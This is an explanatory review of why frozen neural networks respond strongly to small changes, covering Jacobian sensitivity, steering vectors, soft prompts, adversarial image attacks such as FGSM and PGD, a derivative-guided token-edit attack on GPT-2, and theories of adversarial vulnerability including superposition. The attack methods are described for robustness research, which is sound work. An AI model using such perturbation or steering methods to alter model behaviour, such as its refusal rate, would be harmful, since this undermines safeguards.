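# Why frozen neural networks respond strongly to small changes in their inputs, internal activations and context

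## Frozen networks, their interfaces and how sensitivity is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which are set during training. Most networks in use, from image classifiers to chatbots, then run with their weights unchanged, and such a network is called frozen. It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input, which changes between uses, and θ is the full set of weights, which does not.

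A small change to a frozen network's inputs or internal activations can greatly change its behavior. An adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern computed to cause errors, can make an image classifier return the wrong label. Model reprogramming adapts a classifier to a new task by placing a learned pattern over or around the image, and soft prompts similarly adapt language models by placing learned vectors before the text. Steering vectors are added to a language model's internal activations, and can change its tone or how often it refuses requests. Yet a randomly chosen change of the same size usually has almost no effect, so an explanation of the sensitivity also has to account for why many changes do so little.

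### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running total, which is also the easiest way to follow a perturbation through the network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer in turn then adds its output to the vector at every token position. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state.

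In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each text. The layer's other component, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into next-token probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

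Since feed-forward blocks never mix positions, context can reach the answer only through attention. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and positions. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, and that the logits there determine the next token. A solved example at the top of a prompt affects the answer only through the vectors that attention carries forward, so it makes sense to compare a change of wording with a change of activations.

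### Where a change can enter

An interface is a place where someone can change the information entering or passing through a frozen network. There are three: the raw input (pixels or text), the embeddings, and the hidden layers. One formula covers changes at all of them:

f′(x) = O( f( I(x, c) ) )

I is the input manipulation, the change made at the chosen interface, and c is any context that guides it, such as an instruction. The frozen network f then runs as usual, and O, the output alignment, translates the result for the new purpose. For example, a classifier trained on everyday objects and reused for medical scans still returns the names of everyday objects, so O has to map each name to a diagnosis. For a language model that answers in text, O often does nothing. When the change is made at a hidden layer, the formula is shorthand, because I acts partway through f, on the input to the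 remaining layers.

The manipulation takes one of three forms, or operators. Addition adds new values to the existing ones, such as a faint pattern to an image or a vector to the residual stream. Concatenation places new elements beside the existing ones, such as extra tokens before a question or a border around a picture. Transformation passes the input through another function, such as a learned projection.

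In-context learning, the change in behaviour that examples or instructions in a prompt produce, acts through the raw input rather than a fourth interface, because the examples and the question arrive as tokens in one sequence. A misspelling and a set of demonstrations differ in content and in operator, since one alters existing tokens and the other concatenates new ones, but both enter the model at the same location. The practical difference between the interfaces is who can access them. Anyone who can send text to a model can change its raw input, but changing its embeddings or hidden layers requires access to the model's internals.

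### The Jacobian

For a small enough change at any interface, the response of the network is close to linear:

Δy ≈ J Δx

A small change Δx at the interface changes the output by Δy ≈ JΔx, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies this approximation to the map from a language model's hidden state to its output probabilities. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to steering, where adding a vector v to a hidden layer with strength α shifts the logits by about αJv. In that case J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, around 50,000, and one column for each dimension of the hidden state, roughly 2,000 to 8,000. If Jv is zero, the vector has no first-order effect on the logits.

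Suppose a toy network with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian J = diag(10, 0.1), with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of length 0.01 along the first input moves the output by 0.1. A step of the same length along the second input moves it by 0.001. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the direction of the step.

A larger Jacobian also has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own gain. These gains are the matrix's singular values, which were 10 and 0.1 in the example. In real language models, the singular values are very unequal. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) plots them for an averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, where they drop quickly from largest to smallest. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fits power laws to the singular values of Jacobians from four language models.

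*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) summarises the inequality as a single number, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions share the total squared gain. The toy matrix has an effective rank of about 1.001, since one of its two directions accounts for nearly all of the squared gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change at the first layer can take 4,096 independent directions, but the effective rank of the map from the first layer to the last is 6.7. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest gains, however, and a large enough change in a low-gain direction still has an effect.

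A Jacobian also relates one interface to another. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, point out that any change to the input changes the activations a few layers later, and that for small changes a Jacobian gives the direction of the activation change. Every input change is therefore equivalent to some activation change, but small input changes can typically produce activation changes in only a restricted part of the space. Someone with access to the hidden layers can make changes there that no small edit to the input would produce.

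The linear approximation is especially limited for text, because replacing a token means jumping to a different embedding, whereas a pixel can change by a tiny amount. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this limit with a search for damaging edits to GPT-2's input. The search program uses derivatives to estimate which replacement tokens would hurt the model's predictions most, then tests a shortlist of them by running the model. Damage is scored as negative log-likelihood, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to each token, so higher means worse prediction. With edits at up to 30% of positions, the score reached 8.91 with a shortlist of one, which relies entirely on the linear estimate, and 11.65 with a shortlist of 100. Random replacements gave about 8.5, so the top linear guess alone did only slightly more damage than random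 replacements.

### Four questions about sensitivity

"How sensitive is this network?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

One question is how far a change of a given size can move the output if it points in the worst direction. To first order, the output moves by the size of the change times the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is 10 in the toy network.

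Another way to measure sensitivity is by the response to a step in a random direction. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that the average squared response to small random noise depends on the sum of the squared entries of J (the square of its Frobenius norm). In two dimensions, the typical response is close to the worst case because a random step has a good chance of pointing roughly in the most sensitive direction. In many dimensions, it can be much smaller. If the toy network had 10,000 inputs, one with gain 10 and the rest with gain 0.1, a random step of length 0.01 would typically move the output by about 0.0014, while the worst step of that length would move it by 0.1.

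*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives the corresponding result for changed labels. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any particular direction, so random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest label-changing change to cross the same boundary. For an ImageNet photograph, that factor is around 400. The proof assumes that the boundaries between classes are fairly flat. The paper also considers searching for the smallest such change only within a random subspace of dimension m. The factor then falls to √(d/m), so searching 1% of the dimensions finds a change only ten times larger than the smallest overall. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise but still be vulnerable to a fairly limited search. In tests on image classifiers, the formula was accurate to within about 10% for subspaces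 with as few as 1% of the dimensions.

Another class of changes preserves meaning, such as a paraphrase or a different layout of the same instruction. This class is defined by the language rather than by geometry. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity to these changes as the average divergence between the model's outputs before and after a change, over a stated distribution of rewordings. It treats the worst case over all permitted edits separately. The worst case is at least as high as the average, and the average can be low even when one paraphrase changes the output drastically.

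The last question is whether some change produces a particular behaviour. A network can respond strongly to small changes and still be hard to steer toward that behaviour. In the toy network, moving the second output by 0.1 takes a step of length 1, a hundred times longer than the step that moves the first output by the same amount. The linear approximation may no longer hold over a step that long.

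Chan and colleagues measured several of these on one model. With 5% edits, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 on clean text to 4.21 with synonyms, 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with tokens from the search. This is the order the distinctions predict, and in all six models tested, the search raised the loss more than random replacement at the same positions. The sizes of the increases are harder to interpret, because dictionary synonyms preserve meaning only roughly and the search, which picks its positions at random, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The scoring probably also includes the inserted tokens themselves, which would be improbable regardless of their effect on the surrounding predictions. None of the edits was designed to produce a chosen behaviour.

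### Measuring the change and the response

Whether a perturbation of length 5 is large depends on the normal length of the activation it is added to. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that the length of activation vectors grows exponentially with depth in every model it tested, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that it also grows with model size. The same added vector could be much larger than the activations in an early layer but negligible compared with those in a late one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the activation's own length at that point, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures it relative to the typical length at the layer.

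A step that is a small fraction of the activation's length can still be large compared with natural differences between inputs. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studies, activations in three late layers have average lengths of about 244 to 391, but the average activations for an emotional class of inputs and for neutral inputs differ by only 33 to 59. A step as long as the activation would be about seven times that difference, and even a 10% step would cover about 70% of it. Ren and colleagues show that with enough noise in the activations, predictions stop depending on the input and settle into a pattern specific to the model, a response that is no longer evidence of sensitivity to small changes.

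Studies of text usually measure the size of a change by the share of tokens edited. This measure is even cruder, because inserting "not" counts the same as inserting a harmless adverb.

The response must be measured too. The simplest measure is the share of answers that change. A log-probability difference can detect smaller changes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tests a vector for "Paris" by comparing the log-probabilities of Paris-related and Tokyo-related tokens with and without the vector. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the change, p, with the one after, q. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two are identical.

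These measures can disagree. If two options go from 60/40 to 40/60, the answer flips and the KL divergence is 0.08. If they go from 99/1 to 70/30, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.31. Chan and colleagues found a similar disagreement in GPT-2. At 30% edits, random tokens and random words changed the generated text by nearly equal amounts (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the negative log-likelihoods were 8.57 and 7.38. A divergence also needs a baseline. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) reports an average divergence of about 0.26 after tampering with a model's stored attention data, compared with less than 0.05 from ordinary variation between random seeds.

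### Is the sensitivity intrinsic?

Work on reprogramming and prompting has led to the strong claim that sensitivity at the interfaces is an intrinsic property of all neural networks, whatever their architecture. The main support is that convolutional networks, the older design for images, and transformers can both take on new tasks through changes to their inputs alone.

The claim that frozen networks are sensitive to small changes is almost certain to be true if it is read loosely, because any function that isn't constant responds to some change in its input, and adding "not" to a sentence has to affect a useful language model's output. A version worth testing would be that changes that are small relative to the normal signal produce large responses at every interface, in networks with different designs and training data. It would also have to be clear which of the four questions this version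 answers.

Some evidence counts against calling this sensitivity "intrinsic". The narrowing in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* comes largely from training. In OLMo, an open language model, the effective rank from first layer to last was about 326 before training and about 42 after. Novak and colleagues found that trained image classifiers respond less to small changes near their training data than away from it, and that training on random labels makes them more sensitive. So the amount of sensitivity, and the directions in which it is greatest, depend on what a network has learned and where in its input space it is measured.

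Sensitivity can also be limited by design. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer of 145 million parameters trained with a bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline, and matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264. That bound is a guarantee multiplied up through the layers and a poor guide to the network's actual behaviour, since its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. A small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8 and lost less accuracy under attack, though 45% is a low baseline. If the loss of accuracy in large models proves unavoidable, high sensitivity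 could fairly be called intrinsic to networks that are good at their task, but if better training methods remove that loss, high sensitivity is a result of how networks are currently trained.

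## Small changes to images and why they alter the answer

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial perturbations, which fool the classifier but not people, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published an early explanation, along with a quick way to compute a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error L:

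x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each pixel value, so one calculation gives the direction for the whole image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack today, repeats the calculation over many smaller steps and trims the total change back to the allowed size after each step. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Some perturbations also transfer, meaning an image altered to fool one network also fools a separately trained one.

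Researchers still disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include the near-linearity of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns in training data, the way networks pack features together, and the size of the region a network assigns to each class.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly under all of them, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

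Ordinary networks fail this test completely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one such network had an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. Its robustness comes from adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, and from 300 million extra synthetic images. Attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best RobustBench entry drops from 75.22% on unaltered images to 42.66% under attack.

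Progress on robustness has slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a 2024 network first. Some scores have also fallen under closer testing. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%.

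### Many small changes adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close to linear over short distances, and that a linear function with very many inputs is sensitive to a coordinated change. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for larger classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that each value changes by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

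150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the unit's ordinary output is typically about 2. The coordinated change shifts the output by much more than that, and the random change by much less. The coordinated shift is √150,528, or about 388, times as large as the random one, which is the same √d factor that Fawzi and colleagues derived for random noise.

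If this explanation is right, a single step along the signs of the gradient should cause much of the error, and random noise of the same size should cause little. Both predictions roughly hold. Salvatore and colleagues object that repeated-step attacks such as PGD work better than single-step ones, so the network's curvature must matter too. The objection is fairly mild, because small contributions can still add up when the gradient changes direction along the way.

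A bigger problem is that linear functions need not be fragile. A unit that averages the brightness of the whole image is linear, with 150,528 equal weights that sum to 1. A change of 8/255 in every value moves its output by only 8/255. Whether a linear unit is vulnerable depends on its weights, and linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that make units vulnerable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that linearity lets an attacker find the sensitive directions with a gradient, but something else determines which directions are sensitive.

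### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Another group of theories explains adversarial perturbations by the shape of the input space, whatever the classifier. An image whose values are scaled to between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with one dimension per value. In a cube with very many dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the volume, an effect called concentration of measure. A classifier with many classes normally gives each class less than half of the cube. The other classes together fill more than half, so almost every point is close to a point with a different label.

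Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a bound. For an image from a given class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that some change of length at most ε alters its label, is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and a change of length 1 gives a probability of at least 93%. Spread over 150,528 values, a length of 1 is an average change of 0.0026 per value, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The bound covers every classifier, including a perfect one, so if its assumptions held for photographs, no training method could produce robustness.

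They don't hold. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested them on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. If λ is above zero, the class fills an exponentially shrinking part of the cube as resolution rises. The density U must then be at least e^(λn), which makes the lower bound on the probability negative and therefore uninformative. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

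The volumes are rough because the seed collection has only 300 original pictures per class, which the experimenters expanded to about 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. With so few originals, the boxes are probably too small. But λ would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller for the bound to hold for perturbations of the size that work in practice.

The theorem can't settle whether dimension matters here, so the question has to be tested by experiment. The same team shrank each picture to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences. They looked for the smallest perturbations that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose, the mean squared change per value needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on the food pictures and more than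 20-fold on the generated ones. On the food pictures, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5 steps on the brightness scale to 1.9.

Larger images are more vulnerable if the perturbation is measured per pixel, which is what a viewer notices, but not if it is measured by total length. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so the total length of the perturbation on the food pictures rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 even though the change per pixel fell. Part of the per-pixel drop may come from averaging over more pixels. One of the four designs resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its network receives no more values from a larger image. Its threshold on the food pictures still dropped when the image size increased from 256 × 256 to 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the distribution of real images or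 the design of the networks is responsible.

Their targeted attacks show that making an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer is only somewhat harder than making it give any wrong answer. On average, forcing a particular wrong class took a mean squared change 2 to 4 times larger than forcing any wrong class. For the hardest target class, the change was 3 to 6.5 times larger. In practice, the attacks could move images from any starting class to any target class.

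*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) also uses geometry, but avoids the problem with the distribution of images by fixing the input and treating the network's weights as random. Rotating the weights has the same effect as rotating the input in the opposite direction, and concentration of measure applies to the set of rotations. Almost every rotation therefore has a close neighbour that flips the sign of the output. For a fully connected network with 150,528 inputs and suitably symmetric activation functions, the theorem gives at least a 91% chance that a change of 2.6% of the input's length is enough to flip the sign, unless the output is exactly zero. The guarantee for convolutional networks is weaker for photographs because it depends on the number of channels at each position, and a colour photograph has only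 three.

These networks are vulnerable without any training, so learned features can't be the cause of every adversarial perturbation, though they may well be the main cause in trained networks.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the vulnerability comes from the data. Photographs of cats may share faint patterns that people don't see but that help distinguish cats from dogs. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features. Training reinforces the use of anything that predicts the label, so a network learns these patterns along with ears and whiskers. An attacker can then replace the faint pattern with one from another class without changing the ears or whiskers.

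In their best-known experiment, they altered images until a network assigned each one a chosen wrong class, then labeled each image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog was labeled "cat". A new network trained only on this set classified unaltered images correctly. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network would have had nothing useful to learn from them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, include this result among six facts that an explanation of adversarial examples should cover.

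The account also predicts transfer, because separate networks trained on similar photographs should learn the same faint patterns. It also predicts that a robust network will lose some accuracy on ordinary images, since it has to ignore useful information. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network is now only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary one in the comparison above, although it is much larger and had 300 million extra training images. Either other features can replace most of the information that non-robust features carry there, or the extra data makes up for losing them.

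Stevinson and colleagues raise a different objection, that whether a pattern is robust or brittle may depend on how the network stores it rather than on the pattern itself. The same pattern could be safe in a network that stores it separately from everything relevant to the decision, but easy to exploit in one where it overlaps with other features.

### Features that share directions

A feature direction is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for something the network uses, such as fur or a wheel. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network needs more features than that, it can store them in superposition, with directions that overlap. This costs little as long as few features are active at once. When the network reads feature j from an activation, it gets

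aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of the feature and the sum is interference from every other active feature i, in proportion to how much its direction vᵢ overlaps with vⱼ.

Suppose 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "cat". Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 50 by that amount adds 0.5. The small effects add up as they do in a linear unit, but over features instead of pixels. A network can learn to suppress small false readings, and language models may also use this kind of error correction. It protects against the interference that natural images cause, but not against an attacker who chooses which features to raise.

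Anthropic researchers (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced toy models of superposition and suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis extended those models. Their toy network was trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. It represents more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, attacks of a fixed relative size generally did more damage as superposition increased, although the damage dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition. The average overlap between features in the robust network they examined was about half that in an ordinary one.

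Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier with a bottleneck. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network has to pass everything through a narrow layer. Because the true answer follows from a formula, the experimenters could check whether an attack had fooled the network or had really changed the answer. For a linear network of this kind, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is

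δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Wₑ is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbation as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where a random direction would give 0. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and PGD follows gradients. The two would therefore agree in a linear network with or without superposition.

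The control experiments are more persuasive. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. When the layer had only two dimensions, robust accuracy dropped from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. More classes could make the task harder for other reasons, but width also matters when the number of classes is nearly constant. Accuracy was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions and 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions.

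The arrangement of the class directions matters as well as how crowded they are, so two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions can have different weaknesses. Suppose three classes share a two-dimensional layer, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activation along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies at (1, 1)/√2, it is perpendicular to that movement, and the attack does not change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 lies at (1, −1)/√2, it points the opposite way, and the best attack strongly suppresses those inputs.

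The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because researchers cannot adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis instead compared versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, and found that the activations of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but it could also mean that the robust networks use fewer features for any one image, with no less overlap between features.

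Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last group of layers of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated about 126 features, and an image attacked with PGD activated about 351. An image altered by the single-step attack activated only 128. That attack did raise the count earlier in the network, so it may fool the network by activating many interfering features there, or it may work in some other way.

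Stevinson and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in vision transformers, which process images. They put a bottleneck just before the final classification step and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that changes the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the one for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. A network without a bottleneck showed a similar pattern when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions it effectively used. The correlation rose from 0.14 at 29 effective dimensions to 0.79 at 6.

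Overlap between classes shapes attacks on crowded networks, but it predicts little about the side effects of attacks on less crowded ones, at least at the final step. The features that matter in those networks may overlap in earlier layers, where researchers have no ready-made list of features to check. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

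### Why attacks transfer between networks

Superposition also gives a specific explanation for transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation of the input. Transfer therefore depends on whether separate training runs produce the same arrangement. The toy classifier arranges its features so that those that often occur together interfere as little as possible, so correlations in the data limit the arrangements it can learn.

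Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training the toy classifier repeatedly from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Vision transformers trained on photographs from different starting points also had closely matching patterns of class overlap, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

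Shared data alone can't easily explain the 5% figure, because those networks learned the same task from the same distribution. But the figure doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues. The toy task has no hidden pattern that predicts the label while leaving the true answer unchanged. It can therefore show that vulnerability arises without non-robust features, but not how much those features contribute in photographs.

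### How large a region the network assigns to a class

The newest of the five explanations starts from all the images that a network would accept as, say, a cat. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The hypothesis is that the set of images the network confidently calls a cat spreads through nearly all of image space, so every picture of a dog has one of these images close by.

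To explore the set, they begin with an image of pure random noise. They adjust its pixels step by step in the direction that raises the probability of the class, keep each value between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They do this up to a million times and measure how widely the results spread. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

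(Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if the variation is equal in every direction. The other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, uses the distances from each sample to its two closest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

The participation ratio for the ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of the same class. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500, compared with about 20. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had a similarly high figure for "a photo of a bedroom" and the same figure for a caption of random letters.

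The comparison with people is less exact than the figures of 10 and 20 make it look, because those figures describe a collection of photographs, and people can recognise images outside it. For example, people still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

#### The distance formula

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

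(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into. At d = 20 it is (3,072 − 20)/6, or about 509, which is almost the squared distance between two random points in the cube, 512. At d = 3,060 it is 12/6, or 2. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions it does extend into. In simulations the total falls from about 500 to about 50.

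A squared distance of 50 is still too far for an attack. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a squared length of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so an attack cannot reach the ellipsoid from a typical point even in the model's most favourable case. In the real networks with the largest participation ratios, the measured distance falls towards zero, so something other than dimension must be bringing the region so close. A region can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from most points, for example if it is a small ball in one corner of the cube.

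The word "dimension" is also imprecise here, because the perceptual manifold strictly has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any image that it accepts with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a tiny ball of other images that it also accepts. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and a low-dimensional ellipsoid can only represent a region that is very thin in most directions.

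#### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, and that those regions are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, and the regions with the lowest participation ratios were the furthest from random noise, at a squared distance of about 600. Samples from most regions look like noise, but a few from the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These samples come from the classes with the lowest participation ratios.

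These are correlations, and nobody has yet shrunk the region directly to test whether that makes a network more robust. The networks also differ in many ways besides the size of the region, since adversarial training changes much of what a network learns. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of a network with no robustness.

Lower confidence could also explain the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60 to 70% probability to the correct class on images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A fixed threshold of 90% therefore excludes most of the real images that a robust network classifies correctly. A network that was less confident but no harder to fool could also appear to have a smaller and more distant region. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would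 distinguish between the two explanations.

Gradient ascent from noise doesn't sample the region evenly either. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. If such a network classifies nearly any noise image as a cat after a tiny adjustment, the samples are still essentially the noise that the search started from. This shows that confident "cats" lie close to almost any noise image, but it reveals little about the overall shape of the region. In a robust network the search has to travel much further, so the network's gradients change the samples more and the spread falls. Participation ratio and distance therefore partly measure the same thing, and their agreement is less independent confirmation than it seems.

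Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from real photographs, for the class "truck". The distances were slightly shorter than those measured from noise and strongly correlated with them. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but not their use of it to measure dimension.

### Which explanations fit together

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether a small harmful change exists from whether a given search can reach it. Linearity mostly explains why a search can reach it. If a network is close to linear near an image, its gradient there stays useful over a long distance, so an attacker can find the harmful change with little computation. This explanation is compatible with any account of why the change exists. It fits superposition especially well, because overlapping features can produce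 the fragile weights that linearity alone doesn't explain.

The perceptual manifold is compatible with nearly every other explanation, largely because it is more a description of vulnerability than a cause of it. If small changes can push almost any image into the class "cat", the region for "cat" must come close to almost every image, whatever the reason. Salvatore and colleagues see a conflict with the explanation based on non-robust features, because robust networks seem to compress the whole region instead of ignoring a few particular patterns. But a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns could show the same compression.

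The main disagreement is between theorems that imply adversarial perturbations are inevitable and all the explanations that attribute them to training or data. All the CIFAR-10 networks take 3,072 input values, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to nearly 74%, so the number of input dimensions can't explain the differences between them. It may still determine how hard robustness is to achieve, as the experiments with image resolution suggest.

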